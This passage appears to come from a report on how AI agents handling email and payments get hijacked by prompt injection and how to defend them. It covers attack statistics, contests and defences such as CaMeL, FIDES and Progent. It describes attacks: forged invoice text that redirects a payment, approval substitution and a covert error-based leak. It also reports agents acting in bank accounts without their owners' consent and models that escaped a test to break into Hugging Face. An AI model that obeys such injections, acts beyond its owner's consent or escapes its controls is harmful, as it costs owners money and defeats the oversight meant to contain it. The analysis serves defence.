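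Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million failures in a row. Irarrázaval spent more than $500 on 6,000 emails, so at his prices the test would cost about $250,000.

### Why the real limit is looser

Attacks in a public challenge differ from each other, but they aren't independent, because people copy each other's ideas and send variations on their own. At the extreme, 6,000 failed copies of one email would show only that this email rarely works. Nobody has counted the different ideas in the emails to Fiu. If there were only 100, and all the emails based on the same idea succeeded or failed together, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3% of ideas, which is far less reassuring than 0.05% of emails.

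Fiu also changed during the challenge. After about 500 emails, it saved a note saying that it suspected a security exercise. The 500 failures before that note give a limit of 0.6%. The small firm's assistant would have no such note, so 0.6% is the fairer figure for it, though this still doesn't account for Fiu reading its emails in batches.

The most serious problem is that future attackers may be better than the ones in the test, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5. In the model's November 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer through its screen. When the model used extended thinking, a setting that makes it reason before it acts, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal. The published percentages suggest that the test had 14 scenarios, as a later version does. If so,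 Shade failed 2,800 times in a row, which gives a limit of about 0.11%.

The company then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the new attacker hijacked the same Opus 4.5, with extended thinking still on, in 28.0% of single attempts, about 260 times the limit. With 200 attempts, it achieved 78.6% of its goals.

The limit was correct for the original attacker but didn't apply to the new one. Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker was optimised against Claude in simplified scenarios where the model always encountered the injection, so attacks on real users would probably succeed less often. Even so, a buyer who concluded from "0% after 200 attempts" in November that the model was safe would have been badly wrong by February.

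### Three meanings of a success rate

People use "success rate" for the share of attempts that succeed and for the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Sometimes they only want to know whether a working attack exists. The answers can differ widely for the same model.

According to Anthropic, 0.54% of Shade's attempts succeeded when Opus 5 operated a computer with thinking on and no added safeguards. Shade had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, so about 15 of 2,800 succeeded. All of the successes came in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. The 0.54% average is therefore much too low for an owner whose agent does a task like the one where attacks succeeded, and probably too high for everyone else.

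In coding, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at nearly the same rate per attempt, 0.56%, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. The attacker had been optimised on earlier models, and one trained against Opus 5 might have succeeded in more.

The two measures can rank the same options differently. Without added safeguards, turning thinking on for Opus 4.8 raised the share of computer-use attack attempts that succeeded from 6.2% to 7.1%, but lowered the number of broken scenarios from nine to seven. A difference of two scenarios could easily be chance. Even so, a buyer's decision to turn thinking on or off could depend on which measure they used.

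The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded better predicts how a persistent attacker, like those in the Arena, would fare, but only if the test allowed a similar number of attempts. An attacker who rehearses on their own copy of the product needs only one attack that works reliably.

A run of failed attacks, however long, cannot prove that no working attack exists, because there are always more texts to try. The 482nd message to Freysa proved that one existed after 481 had failed. Ruling out every attack requires an argument that covers all possible inputs.

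### What happens when an attacker tries again

If every target were equally hard and attempts were independent, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Readers can check this formula against published results for repeated attempts.

The best-known results are for Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a chart from Anthropic's announcement in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Repeated attacks on the other models in the chart also succeeded less often than their single-attempt rates would predict.

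| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, predicted | 10 attempts, reported | 100 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

For a hundred attempts, the prediction is above 99% for every model.

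As in the Arena, the most likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Repeated attempts soon break the easy targets, so most later attempts go to the hard ones. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't show that 37% of the targets were unbreakable. The test also used a fixed collection of attacks, and a new attack might have broken targets that resisted all of these.

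If the targets differ, extrapolating from a single-attempt rate exaggerates how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Working backwards is worse, because it understates the single-attempt rate. A buyer who saw only the 63.0% and assumed that all attempts were alike would calculate a single-attempt rate of about 1%, when the true figure was nearly five times that.

The figures for one, ten and a hundred attempts come from a Gray Swan benchmark that replays attacks from the Agent Red Teaming challenge that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* credits the benchmark correctly, but several accounts do not. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the figures to Shade's attacks in coding environments, as does VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*. Anthropic reports different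 success rates for those attacks in the Opus 4.5 system card. With extended thinking, they succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, compared with 0.7% and 17.5% without it.

The card has two charts for that benchmark, one covering only indirect injections and one that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The 63.0% almost certainly comes from the combined chart, because in the Opus 4.6 card Anthropic reported 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts with indirect injections alone. Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected some grading errors between the two cards, which may explain part of the gap. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the earlier card, Zvi also discusses the 4.7% right after noting that direct attacks often worked.

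The small firm's assistant takes instructions only from its owner, so 16.5% is the more relevant figure. That is still high when an attacker can send a hundred emails.

Newer models show the same pattern. Anthropic reports that, on the benchmark that has replaced this one, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15. If the success rate had stayed at 3.1% for each attempt, 15 attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time.

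### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

The 3/n limit counts all failures equally, though some attacks come much closer to working than others. Because a model's responses vary, an email that failed once might succeed on one reading in 200. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict how often a model will fail when it receives far more queries than anyone has tested.

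They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If the queries have probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

The chance that at least one query succeeds can be high even if each query is very unlikely to work. With 10,000 queries that each succeed one time in 10,000, that chance is 63%.

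Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad those will be. They measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test, then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the highest scores, a result from the statistics of extreme events suggests a nearly straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues find a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries. Converting that score back to a probability gives the query's chance of success.

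Researchers tested a forecasting method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances from Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They used 900 queries to predict the highest success probability of any query among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all test sizes. The method's predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they make developers overconfident.

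A factor of ten is a wide margin for an owner deciding whether to let an agent make payments, but she would learn more about Fiu from a forecast of this kind than from the number of failed attacks. Irarrázaval had the impression that some emails "got closer." He could have measured this by giving each email to the model a hundred times and counting the leaks, which would have cost about $50,000 at his prices.

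The method breaks down when attackers adapt, because it assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, only in greater numbers. Someone who studies each failure and rewrites the attack is drawing from a different source, and may quickly find something worse than the method predicts for a million random draws. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only attackers who didn't adapt, and they leave changes in the kind of query to later work. No forecast based on the original Shade's failed attempts could have anticipated the stronger attacker that hijacked Opus 4.5, because none of the data came from that attacker.

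The forecasts also depend on just ten data points, the largest test was only about a thousand times the size of the sample, and none of the experiments involved an agent reading emails or making payments. Hughes and others (2024), whom Jones and colleagues cite, found that the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds also grows predictably with the number of attempts. That finding, too, applies to more attempts by the same method.

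An alternative is to search deliberately for inputs that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues object that this can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. The first objection is reasonable for accidents but weak for security, because attackers also search deliberately. Forecasting is therefore better for estimating the risk from accidents and crude bulk attacks than the risk from a thief who wants access to one firm's bank account, which calls for a deliberate search.

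### Are contests worth holding?

Cryptographers argued about this long before AI agents existed. Companies used to offer large prizes to anyone who could break their encryption or get through their firewall, then advertise the product as secure when nobody won. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, rejected that conclusion, arguing that contests are generally unfair, the analysis isn't controlled, and prizes are rarely good incentives. Rothke (2000), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, called hacking contests a terrible way to demonstrate security.

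All three of Schneier's objections apply to Fiu. The contest was unfair to the attackers, who got almost no replies. Nobody controlled who took part or how hard they worked, so the 2,000 senders may have included 50 experts or none. The incentive was also weak. Schneier assumed that a competent analyst cost $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks' work, while Fiu's $1,000 would have paid for one day.

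*Re* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, adds that people who find a way in may not report it, since they could earn far more by waiting until the product is in use. This is a bigger worry for agents that control money. Someone could have found a working attack on a private copy of Fiu and kept it for a target worth more than $1,000. There is no evidence that anybody did, but the contest could not have detected this.

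The economic argument is less convincing for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. At Schneier's rate, its $40,000 prize pool would have paid for about 40 minutes of work from each of the 464 participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study, but they averaged almost 600 attempts each. People evidently enter for reputation, practice or fun as well as money, so prize money alone is a poor measure of the effort behind a result.

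Failed attacks also become weaker evidence of security as attackers' tools improve. Schneier (1998), in *Essays*, recalls Martin Gardner's 1977 claim that nobody would ever factor a 129-digit number, meaning split it into the primes that multiply to make it. Somebody did so in 1994, after computers had become much faster. Attackers of agents don't have to wait 17 years for better tools, since each new language model can also help write attacks.

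Contests can still be useful. Schneier objected to inferring "the product is secure" from "nobody won". *Re* (1998), another reply on the same list, points out that a company with a product at stake also has a strong interest in measuring attackers' current skill.

A single successful attack in a contest refutes the claim that an agent is unbreakable, even if the rules were unfair to the attackers. A crowd is also good at finding attacks that take little effort, such as the Arena's fake control panel, and a developer can then block them before a thief uses them. When many people have tried the obvious ideas without success, anyone who wants to break the agent probably has to put in more effort than they did.

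Contests can also be designed to measure how long an attack takes to succeed. McLellan (1997) relayed the rules of one whose organisers assumed that somebody would succeed and paid winners according to speed. A winner who needed between a quarter and half of the previous winner's time received $5,000, and one who needed between half and three-quarters received $1,000. Anyone slower got nothing. The organisers set the time to beat in the first round at 90 days.

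A contest for agents could similarly pay anyone who hijacks a payment in fewer attempts, or for less money, than the current record. Each win would set an upper limit on the cost of an attack, which an owner could compare with the balance her assistant can spend. A year without a winner would be some evidence that attacks had not become cheaper, but only if the prize could compete with what a thief could earn by keeping the attack secret.

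## How can the surrounding software limit a hijacked agent?

Ordinary software carries out an agent's tool calls, so developers can assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and have this software decide which calls take effect. These defences have mostly held up better against adaptive attackers than filters have. However, they stop agents from completing many legitimate tasks, and a forged account number can get past some of them.

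### Checking actions instead of text

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating agents, calls these measures system-level defences because they work outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is software that checks every request against a policy before it is carried out. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify.

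The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. An assistant summarising mail doesn't need to pay anyone, so a monitor can refuse all payments during that task without looking for signs of an attack.

The crudest monitor removes dangerous tools once the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence. In one of his examples, an assistant looks up its owner's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email tells the assistant to fetch a web page whose address contains the account number. The model may obey and issue the tool call, but the software refuses it because the fence has removed the page-fetching tool.

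The surrounding software must restrict the agent before the model reads an untrusted email. Waiting until just before the agent opens a secret file is too late, because the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier task.

If the software removes an assistant's payment tool once it reads an email, the assistant can still summarise the email, but it can't pay a bill that arrives by email because it has to read the bill first. More elaborate designs keep the tool available and limit how the email's contents can affect its use.

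### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The planning model receives the owner's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planning model refers to by name without seeing their contents.

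Suppose the owner of the small firm asks her assistant to pay the electricity bill in her latest email from the supplier.

1. The planning model requests the email, and the software stores it in a variable.
2. The planning model has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, which the software stores in two more variables.
3. The planning model calls the payment tool with the names of those variables, and the software fills in the values.

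If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send out the firm's key file, the planning model never receives it. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and that model can't send anything.

But the attacker can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer, as Dongol points out. An injection could make the model return the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's, and the assistant would then pay the attacker even though it followed the correct plan. A forged bill would have the same effect without any injection.

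A corrupted answer can also contain anything else the quarantined model has seen. If the planning model gives the quarantined model the firm's tax return along with the email, and then sends the answer to the supplier, the reply could include tax data. So the quarantined model should get only the text it needs for each question.

Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that the design gives no protection if somebody tricks the owner into pasting untrusted text into her request.

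### CaMeL: values that carry their history

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the dual-model design. The planning model writes the whole task as a short program before the system receives any untrusted data. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

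In the electricity bill example, the account number's record shows that it came from an email, not from the owner. The payment tool's policy can block payment to that account or require the owner's approval. The interpreter can also block an email containing the key file if the recipient isn't on the file's list of permitted readers.

CaMeL can therefore catch a changed payee that the basic dual-model design would miss, if the policy covers payees. But the same policy would delay a genuine bill from a new supplier. CaMeL records that the account number came from an email, but it can't verify that the account belongs to the electricity company.

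According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Many owners would accept a loss of seven percentage points, but other models may lose more. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. It found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also caused the largest loss of utility on four of the five. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These may be worse than o3 at writing a correct program without seeing the data, which could explain some of the difference.

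Someone also has to write the policies. Ma and colleagues used the ones that CaMeL's developers had written for AgentDojo. They left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and everyday life, because each setting would have needed extensive new policies. They cite an earlier evaluation in which CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any model. No attacks succeeded either, but an agent that took no actions would have had the same result.

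CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information without breaking its rules. In one, a program stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, so anyone who can tell that it stopped learns that the secret has that value.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. The agent decides on one step at a time, as usual, but the software attaches two labels to all the data it handles. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it.

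When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both has the label

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Before the agent takes an action with consequences, the software checks that the decision to take it came from trusted data. If the action sends information out, the software also checks that every recipient is allowed to read it.

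With labels alone, once an email enters the conversation, the software treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted and blocks any payment. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text in variables, as in the dual-model design, but only when the text would change the conversation's label, so the model can still see data that is safe to show.

Sometimes the agent has to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a bill, before it can choose its next step. The software can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker might be able to change the answer but can't fit an instruction into a single yes or no, so a policy can reasonably let such an answer influence the plan.

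The yes-or-no answer protects the choice of action, but the agent still needs the payee and the amount. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy can require trusted arguments too. For a message, it could require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body. A payment policy could sensibly require a trusted payee and let the email supply the amount, up to a limit.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a fixed attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. After correcting the scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on.

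That zero was measured with favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels could not miss the attacks in the test. A developer labelling a real mailbox has no list of attacks to work from, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. The policies in the main test also didn't check whether arguments were trusted, so the result gives little evidence about whether FIDES would stop an agent from using a forged account number.

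The checks were expensive. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES does much better than an ordinary agent with the same checks, except on travel tasks, but it still fails almost half of the banking tasks. In about 44% of banking tasks, the agent must read data before it can tell which actions to take, compared with 5% of office workspace tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to open a file and do what it says. FIDES is right to block this if a stranger could have written the file, but the user's task is still left undone.

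Some of the other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up the variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the simpler approach of checking each tool call against a list of rules, without tracking where data came from. The rules specify which tools the agent may use and which arguments it may give them. For example, one rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The software refuses any call that no rule allows.

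Because Progent sits between an agent and its tools, developers can add it without rebuilding the agent. Shi and colleagues connected it to the agent-building toolkits LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and to the coding agent OpenHands. The makers of those products have not necessarily adopted it.

Few owners would write new rules for every request, so a language model writes them. It writes the first rules from the owner's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. For the electricity bill, these might only let the assistant read emails from the supplier. After the assistant reads the bill, the rule-writing model can propose another rule that allows a payment to the account in the email.

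By then the model that writes the rules has also read the attacker's text. Progent therefore passes its proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions is satisfiable. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules allow, the software applies the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A rule change can take effect without approval only if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones prohibited. An attacker can fool the model into proposing a dangerous rule, but that rule can't take effect until it is approved.

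Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues set it to approve every proposed rule automatically, to imitate a careless owner. When they kept the initial rules throughout, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the model had read anything untrusted.

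No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address. A busy owner might be less careful.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to ignore malicious text when it updates the rules. The solver addresses this problem if somebody reviews each request for wider permissions, but not if the software approves them all, as it did in the main test. The paper also points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still make the agent give its owner a misleading answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

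### What exactly does the owner approve?

Both CaMeL and Progent rely on human approval for cases that their rules can't settle. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, but people who see many harmless requests get used to approving them, and an attacker can try to make a harmful request look routine.

How precisely an approval is worded also matters. Dongol gives the example of an owner who approves an assistant's reply to an email, but the approval covers whatever message the assistant sends next. An injected instruction makes the assistant send private data to the attacker first. This uses up the approval, so the software refuses to send the real reply. Approving the exact contents of the message prevents this substitution.

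The owner should therefore approve a specific payee and amount for each payment, and the software should refuse anything else. She may still not notice a forged account number, because it looks like any other. She would need to compare it with a number she got from somewhere other than the email.

Fixed rules can do part of this work for the owner. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that the rule-writing model can't override. The firm could prohibit payments to any account that isn't on its list of suppliers, and an email that manipulated the rule-writing model couldn't add an account to that list. The list only protects the firm if the assistant can't edit it, and the owner would have to update it herself when a supplier changed banks.

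### How well do these defences survive adaptive attacks?

Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers had tested software-enforced defences mostly on fixed attacks, as they had with earlier filters and trained models. Shi and colleagues had tried some adaptive attacks on Progent, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published their own test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary step the owner had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

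The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Narisetty and colleagues tried a single handmade template on one small model, with only eight user tasks in each of three settings. They suspect that the politer wording made the attack less effective against the agent itself, so the low rate may reflect a poor attack as much as a strong defence. They also work for a company developing products of this kind, and the study had not been peer-reviewed.

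In this test, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack with Progent, down from 45.2% without it, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A more capable model might have written rules that blocked fewer legitimate actions.

Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo is a stronger test. A language model rewrites the injections over six rounds, using only each one's success rate and no information about the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 28.0% against the classifier PIGuard and 7.7% against Progent. PIGuard had stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on the same model.

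Rewording an injection helps an attacker less against fixed rules, because the rules don't depend on how the text is phrased. DRIFT, another system that Ma and colleagues tested, restricts the agent to a plan made from the user's request, but it also uses a language model to judge instructions as they arrive. Adaptive attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as fixed attacks, though their success rate stayed at or below 9% on the three main models.

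One of their examples closely resembles the electricity bill. A user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker's text, which looked like an ordinary part of the invoice, said the payment details had changed. None of it read like a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. Progent would also allow this payment if its rules let the agent pay any account.

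ROPE, the fourth software-enforced defence in the study, tracks the origin of sensitive arguments, such as the payee, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. Ma and colleagues report that it reduced utility on AgentDojo by at most seven percentage points. Several of them also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

Attacks usually succeeded more often when the user's request let the content the agent read determine more of the task. This effect was much smaller with Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, where attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time even when the request was as vague as "do everything on my to-do list". Progent and DRIFT achieve this partly because they often allow the agent only to read when a request doesn't name an action. This stops the attacker, but it can also stop the agent from doing anything on the list.

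Agents completed far fewer of AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks when Progent was in place. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7%, but with Progent both completed less than 7%. The small loss of utility that Shi and colleagues found on AgentDojo is therefore a poor guide to the loss an owner would see on less predictable work.

The weakest results are for agents that run shell commands, which can read files, install programs and contact websites. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted Progent to check these commands and built a similar check based on CaMeL's main principle. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any of the five models they tested. The table compares their Progent results with those of the earlier tests.

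| Test | Agent's model | Attack | Success without Progent | Success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fixed | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive, handmade | Not tested | 2.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive, automated | 52.4% | 7.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Fixed, shell commands | 46.5% | 43.0% |
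| Nguyen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed, shell commands | 6.5% | 27.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, and the scoring is another reason for caution. A language model judged each run partly by whether the agent had adopted the attacker's goal in its reasoning, so an attack might have counted as successful even when the gate stopped the agent from stealing a key. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also strange, since a gate that only blocks commands shouldn't make a model easier to fool.

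Still, rules may work less well for a shell. A payment tool has separate fields for the payee and the amount, so a rule can specify exactly which payments are allowed. One shell command can do almost anything, and a rule loose enough for ordinary programming may also let an attacker's command through. If the small firm wants help with both its bills and its website, it would be safer to use two agents and give the one that pays the bills no shell access.

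## How should an agent hold logins and make payments?

An agent is safest if it never sees a password, has permission only for its current task, and can pay only accounts its owner has approved somewhere the agent can't change. In late 2026, many people were instead giving agents their bank usernames and passwords.

### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October 2026 article for the news site Axios, that large US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. The customers had usually shared their logins willingly, although most banks' terms require a human to log in. Some agents seemed to act without being asked. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes one that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

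Most of this comes from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks Mills listed, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Mills told CBS News that the agents weren't hacking or draining accounts. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed customer losses in the Axios and Reuters reports. None of the coverage attributes the unrequested actions to prompt injection, and they may have been ordinary mistakes by the models.

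Several banks responded by shutting agents out. Citi bars them from logging in or making transactions but lets customers share read-only data through approved providers, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, drawing on Financial Times reporting. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that the broker Charles Schwab also blocks agents, though its chief executive said major agents make only "tens and twenties" of attempts a week.

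Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash from an account that pays almost nothing to one that pays 3% or more. The Paypers cites an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The security concern is still reasonable, because a bank often can't tell whether a correct password came from the customer, her agent or a thief.

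In November, some U.S. banks tightened controls on their own AI agents. Experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test earlier in the year and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and several banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes limits on how long agents can work, which systems they can reach and which credentials they get. Banks also keep passwords and activity records where the agents can't access them. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that no bank had been affected by such an incident.

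A time limit helps against an agent that spends days exploring a network, but it does little against a diverted payment, which takes seconds. Protecting the records lets investigators find out which systems the agent used and whether a person approved what it did, but it doesn't prevent an attack.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

A credential broker is ordinary software that stores a password or key and adds it to a request after the model has written it. Suppose the small firm's assistant needs to check the bank balance. The model produces a tool call that contains no password or key. The broker checks where the request is going, adds the credential and sends the request to the bank. The model receives only the balance.

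A broker keeps keys out of the model's prompt, so an injected email can't make the model reveal them. This would have prevented the kind of theft that researchers demonstrated against coding agents. But the broker has to send each secret only to particular addresses. If it adds the bank key to any request the model makes, an attacker can ask the model to send a request to his own server and receive the key. The broker also has to remove the secret from replies, because some services repeat part of a request in an error message. And the agent mustn't have a shell that can read the broker's files.

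A broker doesn't prevent misuse, because it adds the correct credential even if the model's request would pay the attacker. Mao and colleagues mention hardware security modules, devices that sign transactions without releasing the private key. These don't prevent misuse either, because an attacker who can get the device to sign a transfer doesn't need the key.

### Tokens in place of passwords

Apps were logging in with customers' passwords long before language-model agents existed. Bloomberg News' *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts to dispute bank fees. Its founder said companies like his could easily get around a block. The banks wanted apps to use a controlled gateway, which limits what data an app can take and how often.

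Meta's Muse assistant connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to apps. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), users either give Plaid their bank login or approve the access through the bank's own portal. The portal is much safer, because the bank can then issue a delegated token. This usually works through a standard called OAuth:

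1. The agent's software sends the owner to the bank's website with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She logs in there, so only the bank sees her password, and decides what to allow.
3. The bank gives the software an access token that records those permissions.
4. The software attaches the token to each request, and the bank checks it before doing anything.

A password normally allows everything the owner can do until she changes it, whereas a token can let an agent read account data but not make payments, and can expire after an hour. The owner can cancel a token without changing her password or disconnecting her other apps. Tokens also let the bank tell which requests come from the agent, which banks couldn't do when agents used shared logins.

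The bank has to set these limits. Schwab is building a connection that lets agents see balances but not move money. It is based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. IBTimes UK points out that this restriction comes from Schwab's permissions and that MCP does not make a connection read-only by itself.

Even with read-only access, a hijacked assistant could leak the firm's transactions. A fraudster who knows which suppliers the firm pays, and when, can forge a far more convincing bill. A thief can also use a stolen token until it expires or the owner cancels it, unless the bank has tied it to a cryptographic key that stays with the agent's software.

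A token for "payments" may also let an agent send any amount to any account. Mao and colleagues recommend giving an agent permission for a narrow task instead of standing authority over a wallet or account. An OAuth extension lets a bank issue a token that covers a single payment and names the amount and payee. But the token may name the wrong payee if the agent read the malicious email before requesting it.

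### Limiting the loss

Spending caps accept that an attack may succeed and limit what it costs. If a bank enforces a daily cap of L dollars, and the owner takes d days to notice and stop a theft, then

loss ≤ L × d

If an agent's spending is capped at $150 a day, an owner who checks the account weekly could lose $1,050, and one who checks monthly could lose about $4,500. Without a daily cap, a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss, because the agent can pay repeatedly.

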